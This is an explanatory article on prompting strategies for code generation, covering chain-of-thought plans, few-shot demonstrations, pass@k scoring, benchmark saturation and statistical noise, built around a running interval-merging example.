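# Prompting strategies for code generation without fine-tuning

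## How a prompt becomes code and how the code is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so the model can write a program from a description in English. Whether the program works depends on the model and on the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. Prompting strategies for code generation are ways of writing the prompt, or of running the model several times in a row, so that more of the programs are correct. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model is prompted to write its reasoning or a plan before the code, while few-shot prompting places solved tasks before the new one. In self-reflection, the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own code, and in automatic prompt optimisation, a program generates prompts, scores them on sample tasks and keeps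 the best.

The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of good code. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning takes data and computing time, and it produces a new model that someone has to store and run. A prompt doesn't change the weights and affects only the model's response to it.

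### Token by token

An LLM handles text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each: a short word, a bracket, an operator such as `<=`. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, trace the models' skill at programming to the open-source libraries and documentation in their training text, from which they pick up both the syntax and the link between an English description and the code that fits it. For a prompt X and a program Y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the probability of the whole program as a product of the steps:

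$$P_\theta(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning changes the weights θ, while prompting keeps them fixed and changes X. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so one prompt can yield different programs on different runs. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an early mistake tends to stay.

### An example: merging intervals

The following task is an invention, and it comes back with each method. The zero-shot prompt, meaning a prompt that states the task and nothing else, is:

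> Write a Python function `merge(intervals)` that takes a list of `[start, end]` pairs and returns the list with overlapping intervals merged.

A good answer looks like this:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
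    return merged
```

The description leaves open whether `[1, 3]` and `[3, 5]`, which only touch, count as overlapping. The function returns `[[1, 5]]` if it compares them with `<=` and returns both intervals unchanged if it uses `<`. Suppose the hidden tests, which the model never receives, include a case where touching intervals merge. If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on `<=` and 0.4 on `<`, about four in ten sampled programs will fail because of that one token, even if every other line is right.

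A program can also fail this task for a reason unrelated to ambiguity. If it sets the new end to `end` and omits the `max`, it merges `[1, 10]` and `[2, 3]` into `[1, 3]`, which is clearly wrong under the description.

With the weights fixed, a prompt can improve the program in only three ways. It can add information. For example, one sentence stating that touching intervals merge will move most of the probability onto `<=`. It can change the form of the output. Code may fail a test script that imports `merge` if the model names the function `merge_intervals` or surrounds it with explanation, and an instruction about format fixes this without changing the algorithm. Or it can make the model compute more before it writes the answer. Each token takes one more pass through the network, so a model that first writes out what happens to `[1, 10]` and `[2, 3]` has done extra computation and can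 use the result when it generates the line with `max`.

It is easy to blur the line between adding information and adding computation. Jin and colleagues measure the value of a piece of intermediate reasoning C by the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C),$$

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the correct program. But if a model derives C from X alone, then strictly C contains nothing about the correct program beyond what X and the weights already fixed, and a decoder with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it. Real models have limited computing power per token, which is why such reasoning can help them anyway. It can repair the missing `max`. It cannot reveal what the author of the tests meant by "overlapping", though it may lead the model to the more common convention.

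### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much a prompt has to supply depends on how the model was trained. A base model only continues text, so it might well follow the request above with a second exercise. The usual way to get code from it is to provide the start of a Python file, with the function's name, arguments and description, and let it complete the body. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, so it responds to the same request with a function. A reasoning model has been trained to produce its own reasoning before it answers, without being asked. One example is DeepSeek-R1, which Jin and colleagues used to generate long chains of reasoning for other models.

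Some developers sell a single model that can run with reasoning on or off. Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.5 on its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard (2026) at 83.67% with reasoning and 75.03% without, on one set of competition problems. A prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking therefore has a different role in a reasoning model than in a base model, and results from one kind may not carry over to the other.

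### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers mostly judge generated code by running it against hidden tests. Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which the first program generated passes all the tests. Programs get no partial credit, so a `merge` function that handles everything except touching intervals scores zero on that task.

Pass@k is more generous. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, defines it as the probability that at least one of k samples passes. Evaluators estimate it by generating n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

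$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then averaging over tasks. If 6 of 10 programs for the intervals task pass, pass@1 is 0.6 and pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or about 0.97. The jump looks impressive, but someone still has to pick out the working program, and when the whole dispute is `<` against `<=`, all three candidates look equally sensible. Comparing one method's pass@3 with another's pass@1 is accordingly a mistake.

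### The benchmarks, and how worn they are

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function signature, a description, and seven or eight tests. MBPP, from Google Research, has 974 entry-level Python tasks written by crowdworkers, with about three tests each. With so few tests, wrong programs can pass. For example, a `merge` function without the `max` passes any test that has no interval nested inside another. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions that add an average of 754 and 104 tests per task, respectively, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). According to Kadam, the extra tests lowered pass@k on HumanEval by as much as 28.9% and changed the ranking of models.

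BigCodeBench has about 1,140 longer Python tasks that require combining library functions. LiveCodeBench gathers competition problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their dates, so evaluators can test only on problems newer than a model's training data.

SWE-bench tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The model gets the text of a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that the failing tests pass without breaking the others. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened. Terminal-Bench tests agents, which are models that run commands, receive the output and continue working. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as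 a combination of a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution.

Most of these benchmarks are now of little use for comparing new models. Kadam now treats HumanEval+, MBPP+, the latest LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with older work. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-saturation even on harder variants of HumanEval and MBPP. Vals AI stopped running new models on LiveCodeBench with the top score at 90.52%, and its newest problems date from April 2025, so a model with later training data may have seen all of them. The top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is 97.00%. BigCodeBench has been public since 2024, so models may have seen its problems in training too.

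Terminal-Bench has held up better because its maintainers keep replacing its tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of version 2.1 and 33.8% of version 3.0. The best score on the 66 tasks of version 4.0 is 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

Besides becoming saturated, a benchmark can be contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions have entered the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from three companies could each reproduce, for some tasks, the original human fix or exact wording from the task. Engineers also audited 138 tasks that one strong model kept failing, and in 35.5% of them the tests enforced implementation details that the description never mentioned, as in the touching-intervals problem. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and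 GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning the software release that introduced it. Memorization can therefore supply details that a prompt would otherwise have to include.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

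All this leaves less room for a better prompt to improve a model's score. If a model already scores 97%, a better prompt can add at most three points, and some of the remaining failures may be caused by faulty tests. Code that passes the tests also isn't necessarily good code. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, though those agents had no chance to respond to review comments as a human contributor would.

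### Sampling noise

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks. If a prompt has a true pass rate p on tasks of some kind, then its score on N such tasks has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). For HumanEval at a 90% pass rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{164}} \approx 0.023$$

The standard error is 2.3 percentage points, or just under four tasks. Since about 95% of scores land within two standard errors of the true rate, a measured 90% is consistent with a true rate from roughly 85% to 95%. The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, 3.3 points, so one prompt would have to beat the other by about 6.5 of the 10 points left to gain to clear the usual 95% threshold. Establishing a two-point improvement this way would take about 1,700 tasks.

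The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists its top two agents at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. The gap between them is smaller than either margin, so their order is not meaningful.

A researcher can compare two prompts more precisely by running both on the same tasks with the same model. Much of the noise comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and both runs share that noise. McNemar's test counts only the tasks that one prompt passes and the other fails. If the prompts were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one.

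Suppose the zero-shot prompt passes 148 of the 164 tasks and a new prompt passes 154, a gain of 3.7 points. If the new prompt fixed 6 tasks and broke none, the gain is probably real, because six fair coin flips all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If it fixed 11 and broke 5, the gain could easily be luck, because 16 fair flips split at least that unevenly 21% of the time. Both cases produce the same average scores, so readers can't distinguish them in a paper that reports only the averages.

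Random token sampling also adds variation, which repeated runs reduce. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, for example, averages three attempts per task. With repeated runs, the two prompts should be compared on each task's pass rate. Repeated runs do not enlarge the sample of 164 tasks.

### Output limits and cost per solved task

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for the prompt and the output, and count reasoning as output. Evaluators also cap the output. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allowed 65,536 tokens per response. A program cut off by the cap fails its tests, so a long plan before the code can leave too little room for the code. Large caps do not remove the problem. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that the errors remaining in version 4.0 include runs that exceeded their output limit.

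The simplest way to compare methods that use very different numbers of tokens is cost per solved task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI's figures for Claude Opus 5 are $1.29 per attempt and a 97.0% pass rate, which works out to $1.33 per solved task. DeepSeek V4 Pro solves three fewer of the 500 tasks (96.4%) at $0.10 per attempt, or about $0.10 per solved task.

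The average cost per solved task can be much lower than the cost of each additional solution. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 13,500 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem with reasoning and 1,500 without. If all tokens are priced as output, at $25 per million, an attempt costs about 34 cents with reasoning and 4 cents without, and a solved task costs about 40 cents with reasoning and 5 cents without. Per hundred problems, reasoning adds about $30 and 8.6 correct programs, or nearly $3.50 for each additional correct program.

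## Chain-of-thought: writing a plan before the code

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting came from work on general reasoning. In *Chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning in large language models* (2022), Wei and colleagues prompted models with solved examples that included the intermediate steps. In *Large language models are zero-shot reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Other researchers then adapted both ideas to programming. A survey by Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), sorts the adaptations into plans written in ordinary language and plans structured like programs.

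### Three ways to ask for a plan

The bare request adds one sentence to the zero-shot prompt. For the intervals task, "Let's think step by step" follows the description of `merge`. The prompt doesn't specify what the steps should look like or when to stop and write code, so the model might produce two sentences about sorting or a page that works through five cases.

Self-planning gives the reasoning a fixed place and shape. Xue Jiang and colleagues proposed it in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023). In the planning phase, the prompt contains a few tasks with their plans, and the model breaks the new task into subtasks:

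1. Sort the intervals by start.
2. Create an empty result list.
3. For each interval, check whether it overlaps the last one in the result.
4. If it does, extend the last one to cover both.
5. If it does not, append it to the result.

In the implementation phase, the model receives the task and this plan, then writes the code. Jiang and colleagues report pass@1 up to 25.4% higher than with direct generation and up to 11.9% higher than with ordinary CoT. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as a 25% improvement.

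Structured chain-of-thought comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*. Their starting point is an old result in computer science: any program can be composed of sequences, branches and loops. The prompt therefore asks for a plan made of those three structures, under a line for the input and a line for the output. For the intervals task, the plan might be:

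```
Input: intervals: list of [start, end] pairs
Output: merged: list of [start, end] pairs
1: sort intervals by start
2: initialize merged as an empty list
3: for each [start, end] in intervals:
4:     if merged is not empty and start <= end of its last interval:
5:         set the end of that interval to the larger of the two ends
6:     else:
7:         append [start, end] to merged
8: return merged
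```

A second prompt then gives the model the task and this plan, warns that the plan may contain errors, and asks for the code. The structured plan shows more clearly than the numbered subtasks which steps belong inside the loop. It also requires a choice between `<=` and `<` on line 4, which the self-planning version could leave open by using the word "overlaps".

On HumanEval with the ChatGPT model of March 2023, Li and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 49.7% for the zero-shot prompt and 52.5% with three solved tasks in the prompt. Adding ordinary reasoning steps to those solved tasks raised the score by less than a point, to 53.3%, while adding structured plans instead raised it to 60.6%.

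The methods in that comparison differed in more than the plan. For ordinary CoT, the researchers sampled reasoning and code together at temperature 0.8, which makes the choice of tokens fairly random. For structured plans, they sampled only the plan that way and generated the code at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. The lower temperature may raise pass@1 by itself. But when they kept the input and output lines and replaced the branches and loops with ordinary steps, the score fell to 55.7%, so about five of the 7.4 points seem to come from the structure rather than the lower temperature. Full pseudocode scored 55.2%, also below the looser structured plan. Li and colleagues explain that a more abstract plan lets the model settle the approach before the details.

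### What a plan can add, and how it can mislead

The touching-intervals problem puts a number on the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|X), the uncertainty about the correct program Y that a plan C removes once the task X is known. If the odds are 0.6 to 0.4 that the tests want `<=`, the uncertainty is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits.}$$

If whoever wrote the tests also writes the plan, line 4 settles the choice, so the uncertainty drops to zero and the plan adds 0.97 bits. If the model writes the plan, it makes the same choice there instead of in the code. It will put `<=` in about six plans out of ten, the code will follow the plan, and about six programs in ten will pass, as before.

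Jin and colleagues point out that with an ideal decoder, the gain in expected log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct program) equals I(Y;C|X). Real models fall short of the ideal by some divergence D, which can be larger or smaller when the model starts from a plan. Subtracting the two cases gives

$$\text{gain} = I(Y;C \mid X) - (D_{\text{plan}} - D_{\text{direct}}).$$

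A plan from someone who knows more than the model can make the first term large. If the model derives the plan from the task alone, the first term is zero, so any gain has to come from the second term, through extra computation that can repair the missing `max`.

The same formula accounts for the harm a misleading plan can do, which is to increase D. If line 4 contains `<` and the model copies it, the model becomes confident in the wrong program. Jin and colleagues write that poor reasoning can increase H(Y|X,C), the uncertainty that remains once the plan is known, but extra information never increases uncertainty on average.

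Jin and colleagues also give an upper limit of L·log₂V bits on the information that a plan of L tokens can convey, where V is the vocabulary size. For 380 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 6,300 bits, while this task needs 0.97. That is far too loose to predict anything about plans of realistic length. They use pass@1 and token counts as proxies for mutual information and do not estimate it directly, so their experimental results have to be judged without the theory.

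### Five prompts, six models

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these prompts, testing five of them on six models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B), Qwen3-Coder at 30B and 480B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5. The Python tasks came from six benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Tasks in 12 programming languages came from HumanEval-XL, a translation of HumanEval. The table gives average pass@1 in percent.

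| Prompt | Who wrote the plan | Tokens per problem | Python, all models | 12 languages, all models | Python, GPT-5 | 12 languages, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | nobody | – | 54.1 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 85.5 |
| Bare request | the coding model | – | 52.0 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 86.2 |
| Structured plan | GPT-5-mini | 200–700 | 56.7 | 76.5 | 60.1 | 84.1 |
| Self-planning | GPT-5-mini | 200–700 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 83.5 |
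| Long reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,000–7,000 | 58.9 | 78.1 | 61.3 | 83.3 |

Prompting for a short plan before the code scores higher on average than zero-shot prompting. Long reasoning scores one or two points higher than short plans but uses roughly ten times as many tokens, so short plans seem like the better choice.

But these gains mix the effect of planning with help from a second model, as the column on who wrote the plan shows. Despite the name, "self-planning" in this experiment meant that GPT-5-mini wrote the plan and another model wrote the code. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the set, received plans from a much newer one, and its Python average rose from about 46% to 55%. The coding model did its own reasoning only with the bare request, which was also the only prompt that scored below zero-shot on Python.

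The gains are also very uneven across benchmarks. When recomputed from the individual scores, self-planning gains four points over zero-shot. About three of those points come from MHPP, a set of 210 hand-made problems with long descriptions, and nearly all the rest come from HumanEval. On the other four benchmarks, the gains and losses cancel out. On MHPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 18 problems with the zero-shot prompt, 46 with the bare request, which adds five words, and 80 with structured plans. The jump from 18 to 46 could owe as much to the output format as to better reasoning, though that is a guess.

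GPT-5 benefits least from planning. On the Python benchmarks, structured plans add 0.2 points and self-planning adds 1.2, and MHPP accounts for the whole gain. On the other five benchmarks together, self-planning lowers GPT-5's score by 0.7 points. Across the 12 languages, GPT-5 loses 1.5 points with structured plans, 2.0 with self-planning and 2.2 with long reasoning. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so a plan from the smaller GPT-5-mini adds little.

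The losses could be noise. Every language score is a multiple of 1.25 points, which implies 80 tasks per language, although Jin and colleagues report 164. GPT-5's two-point loss with self-planning amounts to a net 19 fewer correct programs out of 960, and the 960 tasks are translations of the same 80 problems. Still, these figures give no evidence that GPT-5 gains from outside plans the way GPT-3.5 does.

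Some of the paper's summary statements do not survive a check against its tables:

- Jin and colleagues put the average gain from plans and long reasoning on Python at roughly 5–12%. Their averages work out to between 2.6 and 4.8 points, or 5% to 9% in relative terms.
- They describe the bare request as worse than zero-shot across all models. In their row of averages, the two figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and for GPT-3.5 have changed places. The individual scores show that the request helped those two models by about a point and hurt the other four by between 0.7 and 5.8 points.
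- They credit long reasoning with a gain of 20.4 points in Kotlin. The six Kotlin scores in their tables average out to a gain of 11.0.
- They conclude that self-planning helps more in statically typed languages (7.0 points) than in dynamically typed ones (4.5). Recomputed, the gains are 6.8 and 5.3, and with 80 tasks per language a difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence for anything about type systems.

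To study errors made after planning, Jin and colleagues also gave identical structured plans to a smaller and a larger model of the same family and inspected the 174 cases where only one passed. In 107 of them, the failing program mishandled a type, an index or an edge case. In another 37, the plan was correct but the code didn't follow it. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B planned to simplify fractions with `math.gcd` but left out `import math`, while the 7B model solved the task. The larger model passed in about two thirds of the 174 cases.

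### Whose plan is it?

If much of the benefit comes from the model that writes the plan, a weaker planner should help less or not at all. Jin and colleagues tested this on the multilingual tasks, using structured plans that GPT-5-mini and a fine-tuned 7B model wrote from the same template. The coding models averaged about 72% with no plan, 77% with GPT-5-mini's plans and 69% with the 7B model's. Almost every coding model did worse with the 7B model's plans than with no plan. Those plans were also shorter than GPT-5-mini's, at 150 tokens against 380, so the two sets differed in more than quality.

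Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, separated the two roles completely. They had 13 models write code directly, from their own plans and from other models' plans, with built-in reasoning switched off wherever a model offered the choice. A plan could contain numbered steps, data structures and edge cases but no code or pseudocode. The tasks were 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. For each task the planner wrote three plans, and the researchers averaged the results. These are some of the pass@1 scores, in percent:

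| Coding model | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 27.6 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Only five of the 13 models, the four Qwen3 models and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher when they wrote their own plan first than when they coded directly. Across all 13, planning lowered the average score by 1.3 points. On Code2Bench, a second benchmark with 217 tasks, own plans helped four of the 13. A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol doubled the score of Qwen3-4B. Weak plans also lowered scores here. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3% of the problems directly and 50.9% with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B.

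The formula above seems to explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol's plan gives the small model information it could not have worked out itself, such as which algorithm to use. The small model's own plan adds no new information, and the extra computation doesn't reliably make up for the plan's mistakes.

The remaining question is which part of a good plan does the work. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, took the comment block that a strong model had written above its own solution and placed it at the start of a weaker model's answer. The weaker model then continued from there. They used three strong models and four small ones, again on LiveCodeBench, and varied the comments one property at a time:

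- Comments from a solution that passed the tests raised the small models' pass@1 by 17.2 points on average.
- When another model changed the name of the algorithm or one key step in those same comments, the gain disappeared. Qwen3-8B went from 53.6% without comments to 70.8% with correct ones and 48.2% with the corrupted ones.
- Comments about a different problem cost 20.8 points.
- Shuffling the lines of a correct comment block kept 68% of the gain.

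The shuffling result is surprising because it suggests that a plan works mostly as a set of facts about the solution, and that the order of the steps matters less than the phrase "step by step" implies.

Pan and colleagues then asked 14 models to write such comments themselves, using nine instructions. Among the four small models, the only statistically reliable gain was 4.4 points, for Qwen3-8B when it had to explain every major block. That was about a quarter of its gain from correct outside comments. They also tried an explicit self-planning prompt, and a two-stage version that fed the plan back to the same model, on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B. The four changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was statistically significant.

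Prompts of this kind sometimes help. GPT-OSS-120B gained 7.2 points when asked for comments on both what the code does and why, but lost 13.7 points when asked for a block of 5 to 15 comment lines at the top. Other models reacted in the opposite direction to the same wording, so a prompt's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

Zero-shot baselines can also include planning, because some models habitually open their code with a long comment block. Gemma-4-E4B, one of these models, lost 14.5 points when Pan and colleagues forbade comments. If a model already plans in its comments, asking for a plan may change little.

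*Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from experiments in which each model wrote its own plans. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, self-planning scored below the zero-shot prompt in 10 of 12 comparisons, and structured plans scored below it in six. The experiments limited the plan and the code to 300 tokens each, which may have hurt the planning methods on longer tasks.

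Self-planning and structured plans improved code generation for the models of 2022 and 2023, but these gains are hard to generalise to newer models. A plan from a stronger model helps newer models a great deal, while a plan from the coding model itself helps some a little and hurts others.

### The same request before and after instruction tuning

Training matters as well as size. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, a paper from a student workshop, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They put one comment line in front of the task, "# Think step by step before implementing", and changed nothing else. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, in percent, were:

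| Version | Size | Direct | With the request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Base | 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Base | 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.5B | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7B | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 14B | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |

The request more than doubled the score of the smallest base model but lowered the score of the instruction-tuned model of the same size by 15.2 points. Both effects are far too large to be due to chance. The loss disappears at 7B, and the small gain at 14B is within the noise. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' result for the instruction-tuned 7B model, whose HumanEval score went from 78.0% to 78.7% with the bare request. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, the effects at 1.5B were in the same directions but smaller, between two and four points.

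To find out why the small instruction-tuned model did worse, Ghoshal and colleagues recorded the length of every answer, which they had capped at 512 tokens. With the request, the average answer grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share that hit the cap before finishing a code block rose from 1.2% (about 2 tasks) to 9.1% (about 15). All of these answers failed. If about two thirds of the 13 extra tasks would otherwise have passed, the cap explains roughly 5 of the 15.2 lost points.

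The remaining two thirds of the loss came from answers that fitted within the limit. Among complete answers, the pass rate fell from 66.7% to 52.3%, even though the cap probably removed some of the hardest tasks from the group. A higher limit would therefore recover some of the loss, but not most of it. It is still unclear why the reasoning made finished programs worse. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its instruction data to answer requests for reasoning with explanatory prose, which then competes with the code.

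By contrast, the request shortened the small base model's answers from 317 to 253 tokens and reduced the share of tasks in which it hit the cap from 48% to 38%. In a base model's training data, a comment like this often precedes a careful implementation, so the line may work more as a hint about the kind of file than as an instruction to reason.

The pattern doesn't extend to every model family. The request had little effect on either version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and the average length of the instruction-tuned version's answers changed by only two tokens. The base version of CodeLlama-7B lost 6.7 points. Whether the request helps or hurts seems to depend on the particular model, especially below about 7B parameters, so a developer using such a small model should test it first.

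### Deciding task by task

Since planning helps on some tasks and hurts on others, it would make sense to ask for a plan only where it helps. Ghoshal and colleagues tried to predict this from inside the model. They defined 12 prompt prefixes, among them the plain prompt, the step-by-step request, "Keep the solution simple and readable" and an expert persona. Their router works as follows:

1. The model reads the task once with the plain prompt.
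2. The router takes the model's internal activations at an early layer, about an eighth of the way through the network.
3. A small neural network, which the researchers trained on half of the benchmark's tasks, turns those activations into 12 scores, one per prefix.
4. The model generates code with the highest-scoring prefix.

The extra reading pass takes 84 milliseconds, compared with about 2.6 seconds for generating the code. On the other half of HumanEval, the 1.5B instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 47.6% with the plain prompt, 34.1% with the step-by-step request and 53.7% with the router. It scored 56.1% with the expert persona on every task.

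The router reliably beat the step-by-step request in one of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Ghoshal and colleagues emphasise that it was statistically indistinguishable from the best single prefix in seven of the eight, but it was clearly worse in the other. With only 82 test tasks in the HumanEval half, a gap of several points would often go undetected. The router was also trained on equally few tasks, which is very little data for a network that takes 1,536 numbers as input per task.

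They also calculated that a perfect router would score 78.0% in the Qwen example. This overestimates what a router could achieve, because it counts a task as solved if any of the 12 prefixes leads to a passing program. As with pass@12, some of those successes are luck that no router could predict.

Li, Huang and colleagues instead choose the prompting method by task difficulty. Their system, RoutingGen, uses a separate model, Qwen3-8B, to label each task simple or complex. For a simple task, the coding model gets a few solved examples and writes code directly. For a complex one, it first writes an "intention chain-of-thought", which contains a specification of the inputs and outputs and an "idea", the core algorithm with an estimate of its running time. For the intervals task, the idea might be "sort by start, then sweep once, extending the last interval; O(n log n)".

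The benefit of routing is clearest with DeepSeek-V3. On HumanEval, the intention plan raised pass@1 from 84.8% with solved examples alone to 92.1%. On a cleaned version of MBPP, which has easier tasks, it lowered pass@1 from 89.2% to 80.7%. RoutingGen scored 91.8% and 90.2%, close to the better method on each. Averaged over models and benchmarks, it used 46% fewer tokens than planning on every task. Planning on every task used the most tokens, however, and solved examples alone would have used fewer than RoutingGen.

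The difficulty labels may not matter much for individual tasks. When Li, Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o as the judge of difficulty, the two models disagreed on 23% of the tasks in both HumanEval and MBPP. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B writing the code, the final scores moved by only about half a point, so the two prompts must do about equally well on those tasks, taken together. Much of the router's gain may come from sending most MBPP tasks to one prompt and most HumanEval tasks to the other.

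*SEER* (Gao et al., 2025) trains the coding model itself to choose between writing code directly and reasoning step by step first, but this changes the weights and so goes beyond prompting.

In *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the model writes code directly, runs it against tests it has also written, and plans only if every attempt fails, so no prediction is needed. This execution feedback is imperfect because the tests can be wrong. With Qwen3-4B, only 63% of HumanEval problems had a set of generated tests without errors. Planning after failure still beat planning first. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, Qwen3-4B scored 76.1% with a standard prompt of solved examples. FunCoder, a method that always begins by splitting the problem into parts, reached 81.2% at 8.3 times the cost, while planning only after a failure reached 83.1% at 4.9 times the cost. Yoon and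 colleagues also found that the 4B model with FunCoder often cost more to run than Qwen3-32B answering directly, which scored 83.4%.

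## Few-shot examples: solved tasks placed in the prompt

Unlike a plan that the model writes for itself, the solved tasks in a few-shot prompt can add information, because they come from outside the model. Each of these demonstrations pairs a description q with a program y, so with m examples the model computes

$$P_\theta(Y \mid q_1, y_1, \dots, q_m, y_m, q)$$

instead of the probability given q alone. After several descriptions that each lead to one short function, the most probable continuation is another short function in the same style.

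### What does not count as a demonstration

Researchers use "few-shot" loosely, so papers with the same word in the title can measure different things. Three kinds of material often go by that name or get mixed up with it:

- **Input and output examples for the task itself.** For the intervals task, this would be a line stating that `merge([[1, 3], [3, 5]])` returns `[[1, 5]]`. It is part of the specification, and someone has to write a new one for every task, whereas one demonstration can serve thousands of tasks.
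- **Documentation and repository code.** Documentation describes a function, lists its parameters and often shows a sample call. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) extracts exactly these three parts for libraries that are rare on GitHub. Repository code is existing code from the project. Neither has to contain a task with its solution.
- **Worked reasoning.** In few-shot chain-of-thought, each demonstration contains reasoning that ends in the answer, while a direct few-shot prompt gives only the answer, as *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) defines the two. The structured plans that raised ChatGPT's score on HumanEval came with demonstrations that included reasoning.

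### How one example settles the intervals task

A demonstration can pass on an output format, such as one bare function with no explanation. It can pass on conventions, such as how a project names things and which libraries it uses. It can also settle a decision that the description leaves open. Suppose the prompt for `merge` begins with this solved task:

> Write a Python function `overlaps(a, b)` that returns whether two `[start, end]` pairs overlap.

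```python
def overlaps(a, b):
    return a[0] <= b[1] and b[0] <= a[1]
```

Under this definition, `[1, 3]` and `[3, 5]` overlap. The description of `merge` also refers to overlapping intervals, so much of the model's probability should move from `<` to `<=`.

Now suppose the prompt begins with a different task:

> Write a Python function `can_attend(meetings)` that returns whether one person can attend every meeting in a list of `[start, end]` pairs.

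```python
def can_attend(meetings):
    meetings = sorted(meetings)
    for previous, current in zip(meetings, meetings[1:]):
        if current[0] < previous[1]:
            return False
    return True
```

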